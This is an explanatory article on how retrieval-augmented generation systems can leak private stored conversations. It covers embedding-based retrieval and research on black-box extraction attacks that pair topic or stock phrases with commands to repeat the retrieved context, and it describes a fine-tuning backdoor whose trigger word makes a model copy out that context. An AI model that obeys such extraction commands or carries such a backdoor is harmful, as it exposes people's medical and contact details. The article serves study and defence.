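# How retrieval-augmented generation can leak private conversations word for word

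## How a chatbot comes to search stored conversations

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. First, other software searches a store of text for passages that resemble the user's message and adds them to the model's input. The model can then use those passages in its answer. This lets a company's chatbot discuss last week's price change, or an obscure product fault that never appeared in the model's training data. The store is called the datastore, and each item in it, such as a help article, an email or a past conversation, is called a record.

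The technique works the same way whether the records are public or private. Hospitals and companies have large archives of conversations with patients and customers, which often contain the answer the next patient or customer needs. The archives also contain names, phone numbers and complaints that people meant for one reader. If outsiders can question a chatbot that searches such an archive, the chatbot can retrieve somebody else's conversation and may repeat it word for word.

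### One record, from storage to answer

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. An invented record shows what happens at each stage. Marta Ilves, aged 46, writes to a medical advice site. She says she has had an itchy rash on both arms since she started new blood pressure tablets, and she asks the doctor to ring her on 555-0142. The doctor addresses her by name in the reply and says that the tablets may be the cause and that she should see her own physician before she stops taking them. The site saves the exchange.

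Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. The site's software cleans the text and divides it into chunks, the units that the datastore holds and returns. Operators choose the chunk size. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the technique its name. In *FRAGATA*, Paramés-Estévez, Filloy-Montesino and colleagues (2026) cut long email threads at a supercomputing centre in Galicia into overlapping fragments, partly because shorter, more focused pieces are easier to find precisely. In their experiments for *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept each doctor-patient dialogue whole. Marta's exchange is perhaps eighty words long, so it could easily stay in one chunk, with the name, the complaint and the phone number together.

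A separate neural network then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The Galician system uses 384 numbers per chunk. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the list for a message about "a skin reaction to new medicine" is close to the one for Marta's message, even though the two share hardly any words. The database uses the numbers to find a chunk and keeps the original text alongside them for the language model to read later.

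Retrieval begins when somebody sends a message. Suppose a stranger asks the site's chatbot whether heart medicine can make your arms itch. The software computes an embedding for the question, compares it with the stored ones and returns the k closest chunks. This is called top-k retrieval, and k is usually small; Zeng and colleagues mostly used two. Marta's exchange is about almost the same complaint, so it ranks near the top. Some systems, including the Galician one, also run a keyword search, because embeddings represent proper names and technical codes poorly.

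In the last stage, generation, the software adds the chunks it found, called the retrieved context, to the stranger's question and passes the combined text to the language model. That text includes Marta's name and number. The model may well write the general reply about rashes and blood pressure tablets that the operator hopes for, but it could also repeat her details, depending on how readily it copies from the context.

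Zeng and colleagues write the whole process in one line:

a = M(R(q, D) || q)

Here q is the query (the user's message) and D is the datastore. R is the retriever, the component that searches, so R(q, D) is the search result, k chunks from D numbered d₁ to dₖ. The two vertical bars join two pieces of text. M is the language model and a is the answer. In the example, D is the advice site's archive, q is the question about itching arms, and Marta's exchange is one of the chunks in R(q, D).

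The formula has no term for the person asking. Unless the operator adds a check, the retriever selects chunks only by their closeness to q, so Marta's doctor and a stranger who type the same words get the same chunks. Some products add such a check. Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses an organisation-wide index, but it shows users only the files they already have permission to open, which amounts to giving each person a smaller D.

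The formula also uses the same q for the search and the model, but newer systems often don't. In the customer support system described in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), retrieval is a tool that the model can call when a search seems useful, with a query the model writes itself. The retriever may therefore receive different text from what the user typed.

### Why operators keep conversations

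LinkedIn's datastore holds help articles, learning content and product documentation, but no past conversations. An operator can therefore build a support chatbot without past conversations, though other operators have reasons to want them.

The main reason to search stored conversations is that problems recur. Paramés-Estévez and colleagues index more than twenty years of emails between their centre's support staff and its users. They report that many of today's incidents are variants of problems solved years ago, and manuals seldom record the solutions. In *RAFT*, a system from Microsoft, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise treat closed support cases as the best guide to open ones, because a closed case records both the guesses that failed and the repair that worked. They prefer search to fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a company's own material. Fine-tuning is expensive,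 can make a model forget other things, and needs repeating as new cases come in, whereas adding a case to a datastore requires no training.

A company with no written help material has another reason to draw on stored conversations. *AI Knowledge Assist* (Laskar, Bouvier Tremblay et al., 2025) describes software from the telephone company Dialpad that extracts question-and-answer pairs from old conversations between customers and agents and builds a chatbot's datastore from them.

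The clearest documented case in medicine comes from Stanford. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, computed embeddings for 220,739 messages from a hospital system's patient portal. After a language model drafted a reply to a patient, a second model checked the draft using up to five similar past messages from other patients and the clinicians' answers to them. On a test of 100 messages, the checker's verdicts matched a physician's in 50 cases when it had these past exchanges and in 33 when it did not.

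Email assistants and chatbots with memory also search conversations, though usually the user's own. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail (Workspace Labs)* lists finding information in previous emails among the assistant's functions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude uses RAG to search a user's earlier chats.

None of these systems lets the public search raw private dialogues. The Galician tool is for staff. The Stanford archive had identifying details removed and was used for an internal check. Zhang and colleagues point out that support records often contain personal information, and they want software to abstract or redact it before indexing. Chatbots that answer the public from unedited archives are mostly test systems built by researchers. It is unclear from these accounts how many operators run such chatbots. But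 the precautions take separate work, and the basic pipeline runs without them.

### An attacker with an ordinary account

Most of the research assumes a black-box attacker, who can only send messages and read the replies, like any other user. This attacker has no direct access to the database, the embeddings or the model's internals. Zeng and colleagues define the attacker this way. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does too, and also assumes that the attacker has no prior knowledge of what the datastore contains.

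The attacker doesn't need to break in, because the chatbot has permission to read the archive and does so on the attacker's behalf. On the operator's servers, the attack looks like a user asking questions. A database theft or an employee opening files without a reason would leave a different trail. Bodea and colleagues also count badly secured storage and careless internal access among the privacy risks of RAG, but those problems and their remedies predate RAG.

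Each of the attacker's messages must still resemble a private record closely enough for the search to return that record, and must also get the model to reproduce it. An attack that relies on this resemblance is called a similarity-based attack. The attacker can try as many times as the operator allows and use each reply to decide what to ask next.

Not every study keeps to these limits. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier work and found that some attacks rely on knowledge of the embedding model, which an ordinary user wouldn't normally have. Results from those attacks are weaker evidence of what a casual visitor could do.

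Disclosure also doesn't require bad intent. Bodea and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about financial agreements between companies and receives the terms of a confidential contract because the question closely matched it. The stranger with itching arms is in the same position. The search works the same way for curious and malicious users, but a malicious user also keeps trying and asks the chatbot to copy the retrieved text.

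### Text in the datastore and text in the weights

Language models could leak private text before anyone attached a datastore to them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, and in the process the model can memorise passages of its training text and later reproduce them. A chatbot with RAG therefore has two possible sources of private text, as the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes. Lewis and colleagues called these sources parametric memory (the weights) and non-parametric memory (the searchable index).

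Nobody can open the model's weights and find Marta's phone number. Whether the model has memorised it depends on the training, and removing it may mean training again. The datastore, however, holds her whole exchange as plain text, which the operator can find, correct or delete right away. Lewis and colleagues presented this ease of editing as an advantage of RAG, and showed that they could update what their system knew by replacing the index.

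Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that an outsider could extract text from the datastore. They were testing the hope that it would also be safer to train the model on harmless text and keep sensitive material in a datastore, where somebody can manage it. They filled their datastore with Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023, which the models they tested had most likely never seen in training, so a faithful copy of such an article almost certainly came from the datastore.

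Retrieval can, however, reduce how much a model repeats from its training data. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training text is public and includes emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They gave it the openings of 1,000 training examples and counted how often it continued with something close to the original. On its own, the model did so 213 times. With a datastore of medical dialogues attached, the count fell to 34. When they replaced the retrieved text with fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) of random noise, the count was 211, so the improvement didn't come merely from extra words in the input. They tentatively suggest that a model given retrieved text relies more on that text and less on what it memorised.

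If so, part of the risk moves from the training data to the datastore. In a second test, the same researchers sent 5,000 messages designed to draw out contact details. The model alone output 245 email addresses from its training data, but only 4 when a datastore of unrelated emails was attached. However, it also output 20 addresses and 65 phone numbers from the datastore. This was one small and now old model, so the exact numbers shouldn't be relied on much, but the direction of the change makes sense. An operator who attaches a private archive therefore can't count the drop in leaks from the training data as a net gain in privacy.

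### Research since 2020

When Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020, they used Wikipedia as the datastore, so privacy was hardly a concern. They trained the retriever's query encoder and the language model together. Many later systems leave the model unchanged and just add the retrieved text to its input, which made it easy to attach almost any archive to almost any model.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* as the first study of privacy in this general family of models. Unlike the pipeline above, their system, a kNN-LM, never gives the model a passage to read. At each step it looks up stored contexts that resemble the text so far, checks which word came next in each, and blends those words into the model's own prediction. The private data were Enron emails. The attacker could request completions and look up the probability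 the system assigned to a given text, which is somewhat more access than a chat window offers.

Huang and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on the emails leaked 28 phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, while a model that had the emails in its datastore but had never trained on them leaked 35. Fine-tuning a model on the emails and also putting them in its datastore raised the count to 54. They conclude that a private datastore leaks more than private training. However, the fine-tuned model produced slightly more good reconstructions of whole emails, 620 compared with 591 from the datastore, so it is safer to conclude only that moving text into a datastore did not protect it.

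The first two extraction studies of RAG in its now usual form appeared in February 2024. Zeng and colleagues used Enron emails and about 200,000 medical dialogues. Qi, Zhang and colleagues started with their own test systems, then moved on to customised versions of ChatGPT. The field then grew quickly. Bodea and colleagues, whose review appeared in January 2026, found 72 relevant papers in a search that ended in July 2025, and all but three date from 2024 or 2025.

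When Qi, Sahu and colleagues built their benchmark in 2026, they found that studies of these leaks used different datasets and embedding models. The studies also differed in whether they stored records whole or in pieces, what they let the attacker know, and how they counted a success. Leak rates from two papers may therefore measure different things, even when both papers used the same medical dialogues.

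## How similarity search picks out a private conversation

Top-k retrieval returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the user's message, so the result depends on how the software measures closeness.

### Measuring closeness

An embedding can be pictured as an arrow that starts at zero and points somewhere in a space with many dimensions. The small embedding model *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* uses 384 dimensions, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *bge-large-en-v1.5*, a larger model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), uses 1,024, according to its own page. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in nearly the same direction.

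Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows. If u is the embedding of the query and v the embedding of a chunk, each with n numbers, then

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows:

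L2(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)

Many systems first scale every arrow to a length of 1. The denominator of the cosine formula then equals 1, and the square of the L2 distance equals 2 − 2 × cos(u, v). A higher cosine therefore always means a shorter distance, so both measures rank the chunks in the same order.

In this example, embeddings have only three directions, which stand for medicines, skin trouble and money, in that order. The numbers in a real embedding rarely have such clear meanings. The stranger's question, whether heart medicine can make your arms itch, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). The archive holds three invented records. Each embedding, drawn as an arrow, has a length of 1.

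| Record | Embedding | Cosine with the question | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Marta Ilves has a rash since starting blood pressure tablets | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| B: A man in debt can't pay for his tablets | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| C: A woman disputes the bill for a mole removal | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1.13 |

The sum for record A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Record B shares only medicines with the question, so its sum is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and record C shares only skin trouble, so its sum is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With k = 2, the software returns A and B, so the language model receives Marta's phone number and an account of somebody's debts, even though the debts have little to do with itching arms.

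Scaling the arrows can change which chunk ranks first by L2 distance. If the database held Marta's arrow at twice the length, (1.2, 1.6, 0), its cosine with the question would still be 0.96, but its L2 distance would rise to 1.08 and the man in debt would rank first. Chroma, the database that Zeng and colleagues used, ranks by squared L2 distance unless the operator chooses another measure. Squaring doesn't change the order, so unscaled arrows can change Chroma's ranking too. With a large archive, Chroma avoids measuring the distance to every chunk. It links neighbouring embeddings in a layered graph, and each search starts in a sparse top layer and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the query.

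### What the ranking leaves out

Plain top-k retrieval selects chunks by rank, so it always returns k chunks if the datastore holds that many. If the operator deleted Marta's record, the same question would retrieve B and C. A question about tomorrow's weather in Lisbon would also retrieve two patients' records.

A similarity score is a poor guide to whether a chunk is relevant. BAAI warns that its models' scores tend to fall between about 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't show that two sentences are similar. Version 1.5 reduces this problem, but BAAI still advises looking at the order of the scores, not their absolute values. Hugging Face's *e5 small v2* gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.0 for a model from another family. An operator who wants the search to return only chunks above a minimum score therefore has to set that threshold separately for each embedding model.

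The ranking also doesn't depend on who may read a chunk. Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyBench*, measured how often this matters when a personal assistant talks to other people on its owner's behalf. They used a language model to invent 48 people in four communities, along with nearly 32,000 chats, emails, blog posts and purchase records. Some documents contained a secret and came with a list of the people allowed to know it. Each person's assistant searched that person's archive with Chroma and all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Another language model then played an acquaintance and talked with the assistant for up to ten rounds, either asking about the secret directly or leading the conversation towards it.

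When the acquaintance had no right to know, the search still fetched a document with a secret in 62.8% of the turns. The rate was 61.8% for indirect conversation and 63.8% for direct questions. Adding an instruction to protect the owner's secrets left the overall rate at 62.3%, as one would expect, because the instruction goes to the model that writes the answer and doesn't affect how the search ranks documents. The people and their secrets were synthetic, and the acquaintances were trying to reach the secrets, so ordinary small talk would probably bring up fewer of them. But the experiment shows that a retriever with no access rules can return restricted text when the conversation comes near its subject.

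### Why one patient's question finds another's

An embedding model learns from pairs of texts what counts as close. According to Hugging Face, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 began as a small pretrained language model and was trained further on about 1.17 billion pairs. Each training step took a batch of 1,024 pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every possible pairing of their texts. It then adjusted the model so that each text scored higher with its true partner than with the other texts in the batch. This method is called contrastive learning, and BAAI also used it to train its models.

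The choice of training pairs explains much of what similarity search does in a medical archive. More than 77 million of the pairs were duplicate questions from WikiAnswers, asked by different people in different words. Tens of millions more paired a question with its answer. The model therefore learned to place a question close to other versions of it and to text that answers it.

A stored doctor-patient dialogue fits both patterns. It opens with a patient's question, which may be nearly a duplicate of the stranger's, and continues with an answer that would also suit the stranger. Marta wrote about a rash and new tablets, and the stranger wrote about itching and heart medicine, but by the standard used in training they asked the same question. This similarity also makes the archive useful, because a search that could not match the stranger's question with Marta's would also fail to find the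 doctor's advice.

The stranger's question is much shorter than Marta's exchange, but that doesn't prevent a match either, because developers build these models to find long passages from short queries. BAAI suggests a fixed instruction that operators can add before such queries, though it says that leaving it out reduces accuracy only slightly.

Names probably matter much less. People with different names can ask duplicate questions, so the training gives a name little influence on where a question ends up. A stranger with a similar complaint can find Marta's exchange without having heard of her. The risk is also uneven. A question about back pain brings up only two dialogues from an archive that contains a thousand on the subject, but if the archive contains a single dialogue about some rare disease, almost anyone who asks about that disease will retrieve it.

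Embedding models have a length limit, so the search may compare only part of the text it returns. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off its input after 256 word pieces, and bge-large-en-v1.5 has a limit of 512 tokens. If an operator stores a long dialogue as one chunk, the end may not affect the embedding, but the database can still store and return the full text. If a query then matched a symptom mentioned in the first line, the language model would also receive a phone number from the last line.

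### 250 messages against two archives

Zeng and colleagues tested how much of an archive a black-box attacker could retrieve this way. They built one datastore from about 200,000 doctor-patient dialogues from the medical advice service HealthCareMagic and another from about 500,000 Enron emails. Each dialogue or email was one chunk. They embedded the chunks with bge-large-en-v1.5, stored them in Chroma, and retrieved the two nearest by L2 distance for each query (k = 2). They generated answers with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

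Each attacking message had an information part to steer the search and a command part to get the model to repeat what the search found. The researchers sent 250 messages in each test. In the untargeted test, the information part was a random snippet of at most 15 tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the targeted test on the medical archive, it was a request for information about a named disease.

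With two chunks retrieved for each message, 250 messages could bring up at most 500 different dialogues. The disease questions retrieved 445. The random web text retrieved 331, even though it generally had nothing to do with medicine. These counts were the same for all three language models because the search finishes before the language model receives anything.

The figure of 331 follows directly from ranking dialogues without requiring a minimum similarity. A snippet about car insurance or a football match has no good match among medical dialogues, but the search still returns the two nearest. An attacker who knows nothing about an archive can therefore get the search to return private text. Knowing the archive's subject helps, and for a chatbot on a medical site the subject is easy to guess.

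The command part caused some of the gap between 331 and 500. The software computes one embedding for the whole message, so the words that all 250 messages share make their embeddings more similar, and the search returns the same dialogues repeatedly. When Zeng and colleagues left the command part out, random web text retrieved 442 distinct medical dialogues, compared with 332 in a matching run that included it. A longer command reduced the count to 266. The effect was much smaller for the disease questions, which retrieved 472 without the command part and 449 with it, presumably because the name of a disease affects the embedding enough to keep the messages distinct.

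On the Enron emails, random web text did better and retrieved 452 distinct records, probably because office emails cover more subjects than medical dialogues, so unrelated snippets end up near different emails. The targeted messages for this archive used phrases that tend to precede contact details. They retrieved only 322 distinct emails, likely because such phrases resemble one another.

A larger k retrieves more records. In a further run on the Enron archive, 250 messages containing random web text retrieved 239 distinct emails when k was 1, 475 when it was 2 and 921 when it was 4. Nearly every extra place in the search results therefore held an email that the attacker had not yet retrieved.

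The 445 retrieved dialogues were only about 0.2% of the medical datastore, but 250 messages were enough to retrieve them, and anyone with a script could send more. A retrieved dialogue has not necessarily leaked, since the language model may not repeat it.

### Does the embedding model make a difference?

Zeng and colleagues repeated the tests with two other embedding models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and e5-base-v2. The table shows how many distinct records each one retrieved, again out of 500 places.

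| Archive and information part | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | bge-large-en-v1.5 | e5-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues, random web text | 434 | 331 | 478 |
| Medical dialogues, disease questions | 465 | 445 | 446 |
| Enron emails, random web text | 476 | 476 | 461 |
| Enron emails, phrases that precede contact details | 385 | 312 | 278 |

(The Enron figures for bge-large-en-v1.5 differ a little from the 452 and 322 of the main tests, so differences of this size between models shouldn't count for much.)

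The embedding model mattered most for random web text on the medical archive, where the number of dialogues retrieved ranged from 331 to 478. It hardly mattered for disease questions. A plausible explanation is that all three models match a question about diabetes to much the same dialogues, but when a snippet has no real match, small differences between the models determine which dialogue is nearest. No model was consistently the safest, since e5-base-v2 retrieved the most medical dialogues with random text but the fewest emails with the targeted phrases. *ALDEN* (2026), which studies a later attack, also reports similar results across embedding models on health data. An operator therefore can't expect much protection from switching models.

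Some attacks compute their messages to suit the numbers that a particular embedding model produces, so it helps the attacker to know which model the operator uses. For their 2026 benchmark, Qi, Sahu and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three embedding models for the attacker and the same three for the operator, with the Enron emails as the archive. These attacks worked well when both sides had the same model and much worse when they didn't. The messages were not natural language, and two models can give such a string quite different positions.

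Messages in ordinary language carried over from one model to another with little loss, and matching the operator's model brought no advantage. This makes sense because developers train all these models to represent the meaning of ordinary sentences, so each model places a question about a rash near other questions about rashes. Keeping the embedding model's name secret therefore does nothing about a visitor who types normal questions, though it may hinder a specialist with a calculated attack.

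The benchmark also included Chinese and Vietnamese medical archives, for which it used a multilingual embedding model instead of the English one. The attacks that the researchers tried on these archives followed the same overall pattern as in English. In one test, messages that looked like ordinary requests for information filled about 16% of the retrieved places with distinct records from the Chinese archive and 24% from the Vietnamese one, compared with an average of 24.5% across the four English datasets.

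### Whole records, pieces and facts

The operator also decides what a chunk is, and Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared three kinds on the medical dialogues and the Enron emails. The first datastore held whole records, as in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. For the second, they joined the records together and cut the text into pieces of fixed length, each overlapping the next by 20%. For the third, they extracted facts as triplets, each made up of two things and the relation between them. Marta's exchange might yield "Marta Ilves, has, itchy rash" and "Marta Ilves, phone number, 555-0142".

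The researchers made a fixed list of important private details, counted how many of them the search retrieved, and divided by the number of tokens retrieved. Counting retrieved chunks would make little sense here, since a triplet has a few words and a dialogue may have hundreds. Per token, fixed-length pieces exposed the least under every attack they tried, triplets exposed the most, and whole records came in between. They attribute the low figure for fixed-length pieces to the cuts, which break up a continuous account, and to the overlap between pieces, which makes the search return some words twice. Triplets leave out greetings and filler, so private details make up a larger share of what remains.

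This is a rate per token, so a format that states the same details in fewer tokens scores higher. If Marta's exchange is 100 tokens long and contains three private details, and three triplets with the same details take up 30 tokens, the triplets score more than three times as high, although an attacker who retrieved everything would learn the same three things. For a fixed k, the dialogues could even leak more, because two whole dialogues contain everything that two patients told their doctors, while two triplets contain only two facts. The result is a good reason not to assume that a table of facts is safer than raw conversation, but it doesn't show which format leaks the most per message.

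If the software joins records before cutting them into fixed-length pieces, one piece can contain the end of one patient's dialogue and the beginning of the next. A question that matches the first patient then also retrieves part of the second patient's dialogue. Cutting also doesn't reliably separate a name from a phone number. For example, Marta's message ends with her number, and the doctor's reply immediately after begins with her name.

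## How generic phrases act as triggers

The stranger's message about itching arms retrieves Marta's exchange because both concern the same complaint. A message can also match a record because it makes the same kind of request, even if the sender doesn't know what the record is about. Zeng and colleagues relied on this in their targeted test on the Enron emails, using phrases that tend to precede contact details, such as "Please call me at".

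Suppose an office archive contains this email from Tom Reyes: "I'm out on Thursday. Please call me at 555-0177 if the contract arrives." Much of this short email is a request for a phone call, so the request strongly influences the email's embedding. The attacker's phrase expresses little besides the same request. The two embeddings are therefore likely to be close, and the search is likely to rank Tom's email above one about gas prices or next year's budget. The attacker doesn't need to know that Tom exists.

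A language model without a datastore would continue the same phrase, perhaps with a number it had memorised or made up. In a RAG system, the software first uses the phrase to search the datastore, so the model receives real emails that contain real numbers.

### Why the missing name and number don't matter

The attacker's phrase still matches Tom's email, even though it lacks the email's name and number, because embeddings seem to represent such details poorly.

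*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models, including the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 model that Zeng and colleagues used, on 1,000 synthetic questions about finance. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. For a question about who owns over 15% of a company, for example, one answer named an investor with 20% and the other an investor with 5%. The right answer's embedding should be closer to the question's. On average, it was closer in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and with four-digit numbers the models did no better than guessing. The test is harder than necessary for this purpose, because an embedding could reflect that two numbers differ without reflecting which is larger. Still, the results suggest that the digits of a phone number have little effect on an email's embedding.

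Names of little-known people cause similar trouble. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) reports that an early embedding-based retriever did well on questions about famous people and places but quickly got worse as the names became rarer, while a keyword search was less affected. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, calls the problem "entity blindness" and extends it to serial numbers. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports that newer embedding models also often missed specific things and events mentioned in short image captions, regardless of the models' size or training data.

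An attacker who wants Tom's number may therefore struggle to find it by typing his name, at least if the system has no keyword search. But this doesn't protect Tom from an attacker who will take anybody's number. The targeted queries in these studies search for a type of information, and whose information they return is a matter of chance.

### Asking about a disease

For the medical dialogues, the published example is "I want some information about" followed by the name of a disease. Unlike the phrase about phone calls, this one names a topic. Embedding models also handle disease names much more easily than the names of private people, because disease names are common in medical text and many patients use the same ones.

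Most of the attacker's query resembles the opening of many stored dialogues, and the disease name determines which of them are closest. That name is the only specific detail the attacker supplies, and anyone can look it up. The retrieved dialogue contains details about a patient, which may include their age, their medicines and how the illness began.

A worried patient could send the same sentence. In one run, Zeng and colleagues sent 250 such requests to the smaller Llama 2 model without the command to repeat the context. Its answers still contained 42 copied excerpts that met their criterion for success, compared with 105 when the requests included the command.

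### The difference from a planted trigger

In computer security, a trigger is usually something an attacker has planted. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who slips a small number of doctored examples into a language model's fine-tuning data. The examples teach the model to copy out its retrieved context whenever a certain word appears in the user's message. The model behaves normally without that word, so its operator has little reason to be suspicious.

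With doctored examples making up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the planted word succeeded in 94.1% of attempts on average across four sets of medical questions. The model was Gemma-2B-IT, a small model from Google. Ordinary requests to repeat the context succeeded less than 1% of the time on the same model. The tampering therefore created a leak that was almost absent before. (The datastores in this study held medical literature and Wikipedia articles, so the copied text wasn't private.)

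Peng and colleagues describe earlier attacks that add malicious documents to the datastore, for instance to make a system refuse any question that contains a chosen trigger. These attackers need write access to the datastore, which an ordinary user of a medical chatbot usually lacks.

An attacker can use the phrase "Please call me at" without altering the model or the archive. It works because office workers tend to ask for phone calls in similar words, and the embedding model is built to place similar texts together. An operator who discovers a planted trigger can remove the doctored data or the malicious document, but with a stock phrase there is nothing comparable to remove, since the emails are genuine and the search is working as intended.

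### What the targeted queries extracted

The next table shows what the three language models revealed when Zeng and colleagues sent 250 targeted messages to each archive. An answer counts as containing copied text if at least 20 of its tokens come directly from the archive.

| Archive and model | Queries that produced copied text | Distinct copied excerpts | Targeted information |
|---|---|---|---|
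| Dialogues, Llama 2 7B | 118 | 135 | 89 disease-matched excerpts |
| Dialogues, Llama 2 13B | 54 | 58 | 41 disease-matched excerpts |
| Dialogues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 183 | 195 | 148 disease-matched excerpts |
| Emails, Llama 2 7B | 46 | 41 | 107 personal details |
| Emails, Llama 2 13B | 117 | 100 | 256 personal details |
| Emails, GPT-3.5-turbo | 129 | 106 | 205 personal details |

The last column means something different for each archive. For the dialogues, Zeng and colleagues counted a success only if the retrieved text contained the disease's name and the model copied part of that text. For the emails, they counted the personal identifiers from the archive, such as phone numbers and email addresses, that appeared in the answers.

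The 148 disease-matched excerpts can't be counted as 148 identified patients, because the criterion doesn't require a name or any other identifier. A passage of general advice from the doctor could meet it. The email figures do count identifiers, but one signature can contain an office number, a mobile number and an address, so the 256 details may belong to far fewer than 256 people. An answer can also reveal a phone number without copying 20 tokens around it, which helps explain how the smaller Llama model revealed 107 details although only 46 of its answers contained copied text.

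Depending on the model, 22% to 73% of the queries produced copied text from the dialogues, and 18% to 52% did from the emails. All three models received the same retrieved chunks, so the rates differ because some models copied them more readily than others. The larger Llama model copied the least from the dialogues but revealed the most details from the emails, so no single ranking of the models holds for both archives.

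Newer models revealed less in a similar test. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sent 250 messages with the same kind of stock phrases to a plain RAG system that held 5,000 Enron emails. They obtained 53 personal details with DeepSeek-V3, 48 with Qwen-Turbo and 46 with GPT-4o-mini. The drop doesn't show that newer models are safer, because the archive was a hundredth of the size and the command part of each message asked for a list of people, things and relationships instead of the text itself.

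They had designed that command for systems that turn an archive into a network of such people and things before searching it. Against one of these, Microsoft's GraphRAG, the same test yielded between 542 and 727 details. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network makes separate details easier to extract. (Their medical result for plain RAG is hard to use. They report 207 successes for each of the three models, and a success required copied text, yet they also report that none of the answers contained any.)

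### Does the phrase cause the leak?

The results are consistent with the idea that stock phrases retrieve the kind of messages they usually appear in, but they don't prove it. Enron emails often contain signatures and forwarded headers, so almost any selection of them would include some phone numbers and addresses. Zeng and colleagues reported personal details only for the targeted messages, not for random web text, so we can't tell how many of the 107 to 256 details came out because of the phrases.

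Some other figures support this explanation. When the search returned only the nearest email for each message, the smaller Llama model still revealed 140 contact details and GPT-3.5-turbo revealed 200. The searches had returned fewer than 170 different emails in each case, so the nearest match must often have contained a contact detail. On the medical archive, the number of disease-matched excerpts was 66% to 76% of the number of distinct copied excerpts. If the disease-matched excerpts were all among the copied ones, most of what the models copied came from dialogues that mentioned the right disease.

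The phrases might also work because retrievers favor superficial features of a document. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, compared pairs of documents that differed in one respect, using 250 questions for each comparison. The retrievers they tested gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, repeated the exact words of the query, or had the relevant sentence at the beginning. When several of these biases worked against the document with the answer, the retrievers chose it less than 10% of the time.

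A two-line email that contains the words "Please call me at" has all three advantages, so it could rank first because of its length and wording, even if the embedding represented its purpose only roughly. If retrieval depends on similar meaning, the phrase should also find an email that gives out a number in quite different words, but it should often miss that email if retrieval depends on exact wording. Fayyaz and colleagues used Wikipedia passages and different embedding models from those Zeng and colleagues used, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right for emails. Probably both effects contribute, and the result for Tom is the same either way.

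### Hubs and crowded embeddings

The geometry of embeddings may also explain why unspecific messages retrieve private records. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many others, while most points are neighbours of few or none. Researchers call this hubness, and they call those few points hubs. If a patient's dialogue were a hub, many unrelated questions would retrieve it.

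Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, looked for hubs in text embeddings, which are texts that are near neighbours of unusually many others. For each text x, they counted N₁₀(x), the number of texts that have x among their ten nearest neighbours. The average of N₁₀ is always 10, because every text has ten nearest neighbours, so hubs appear as a long upper tail in the distribution. Skewness measures this asymmetry and is 0 for a symmetrical distribution. With four widely used embedding models, skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 for posts to internet discussion groups, but only about 2 for news articles and Yahoo Answers questions. Some of the largest hubs among the discussion posts were blank texts.

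Nobody in this line of research has shown that hubs explain leaks from stored dialogues. Of the three collections, the Yahoo questions are the most similar to patients' questions, and their hubness was low, although all four models had seen Yahoo Answers in training. The discussion posts are more like office emails, so an email archive might contain strong hubs, but nobody has counted them yet.

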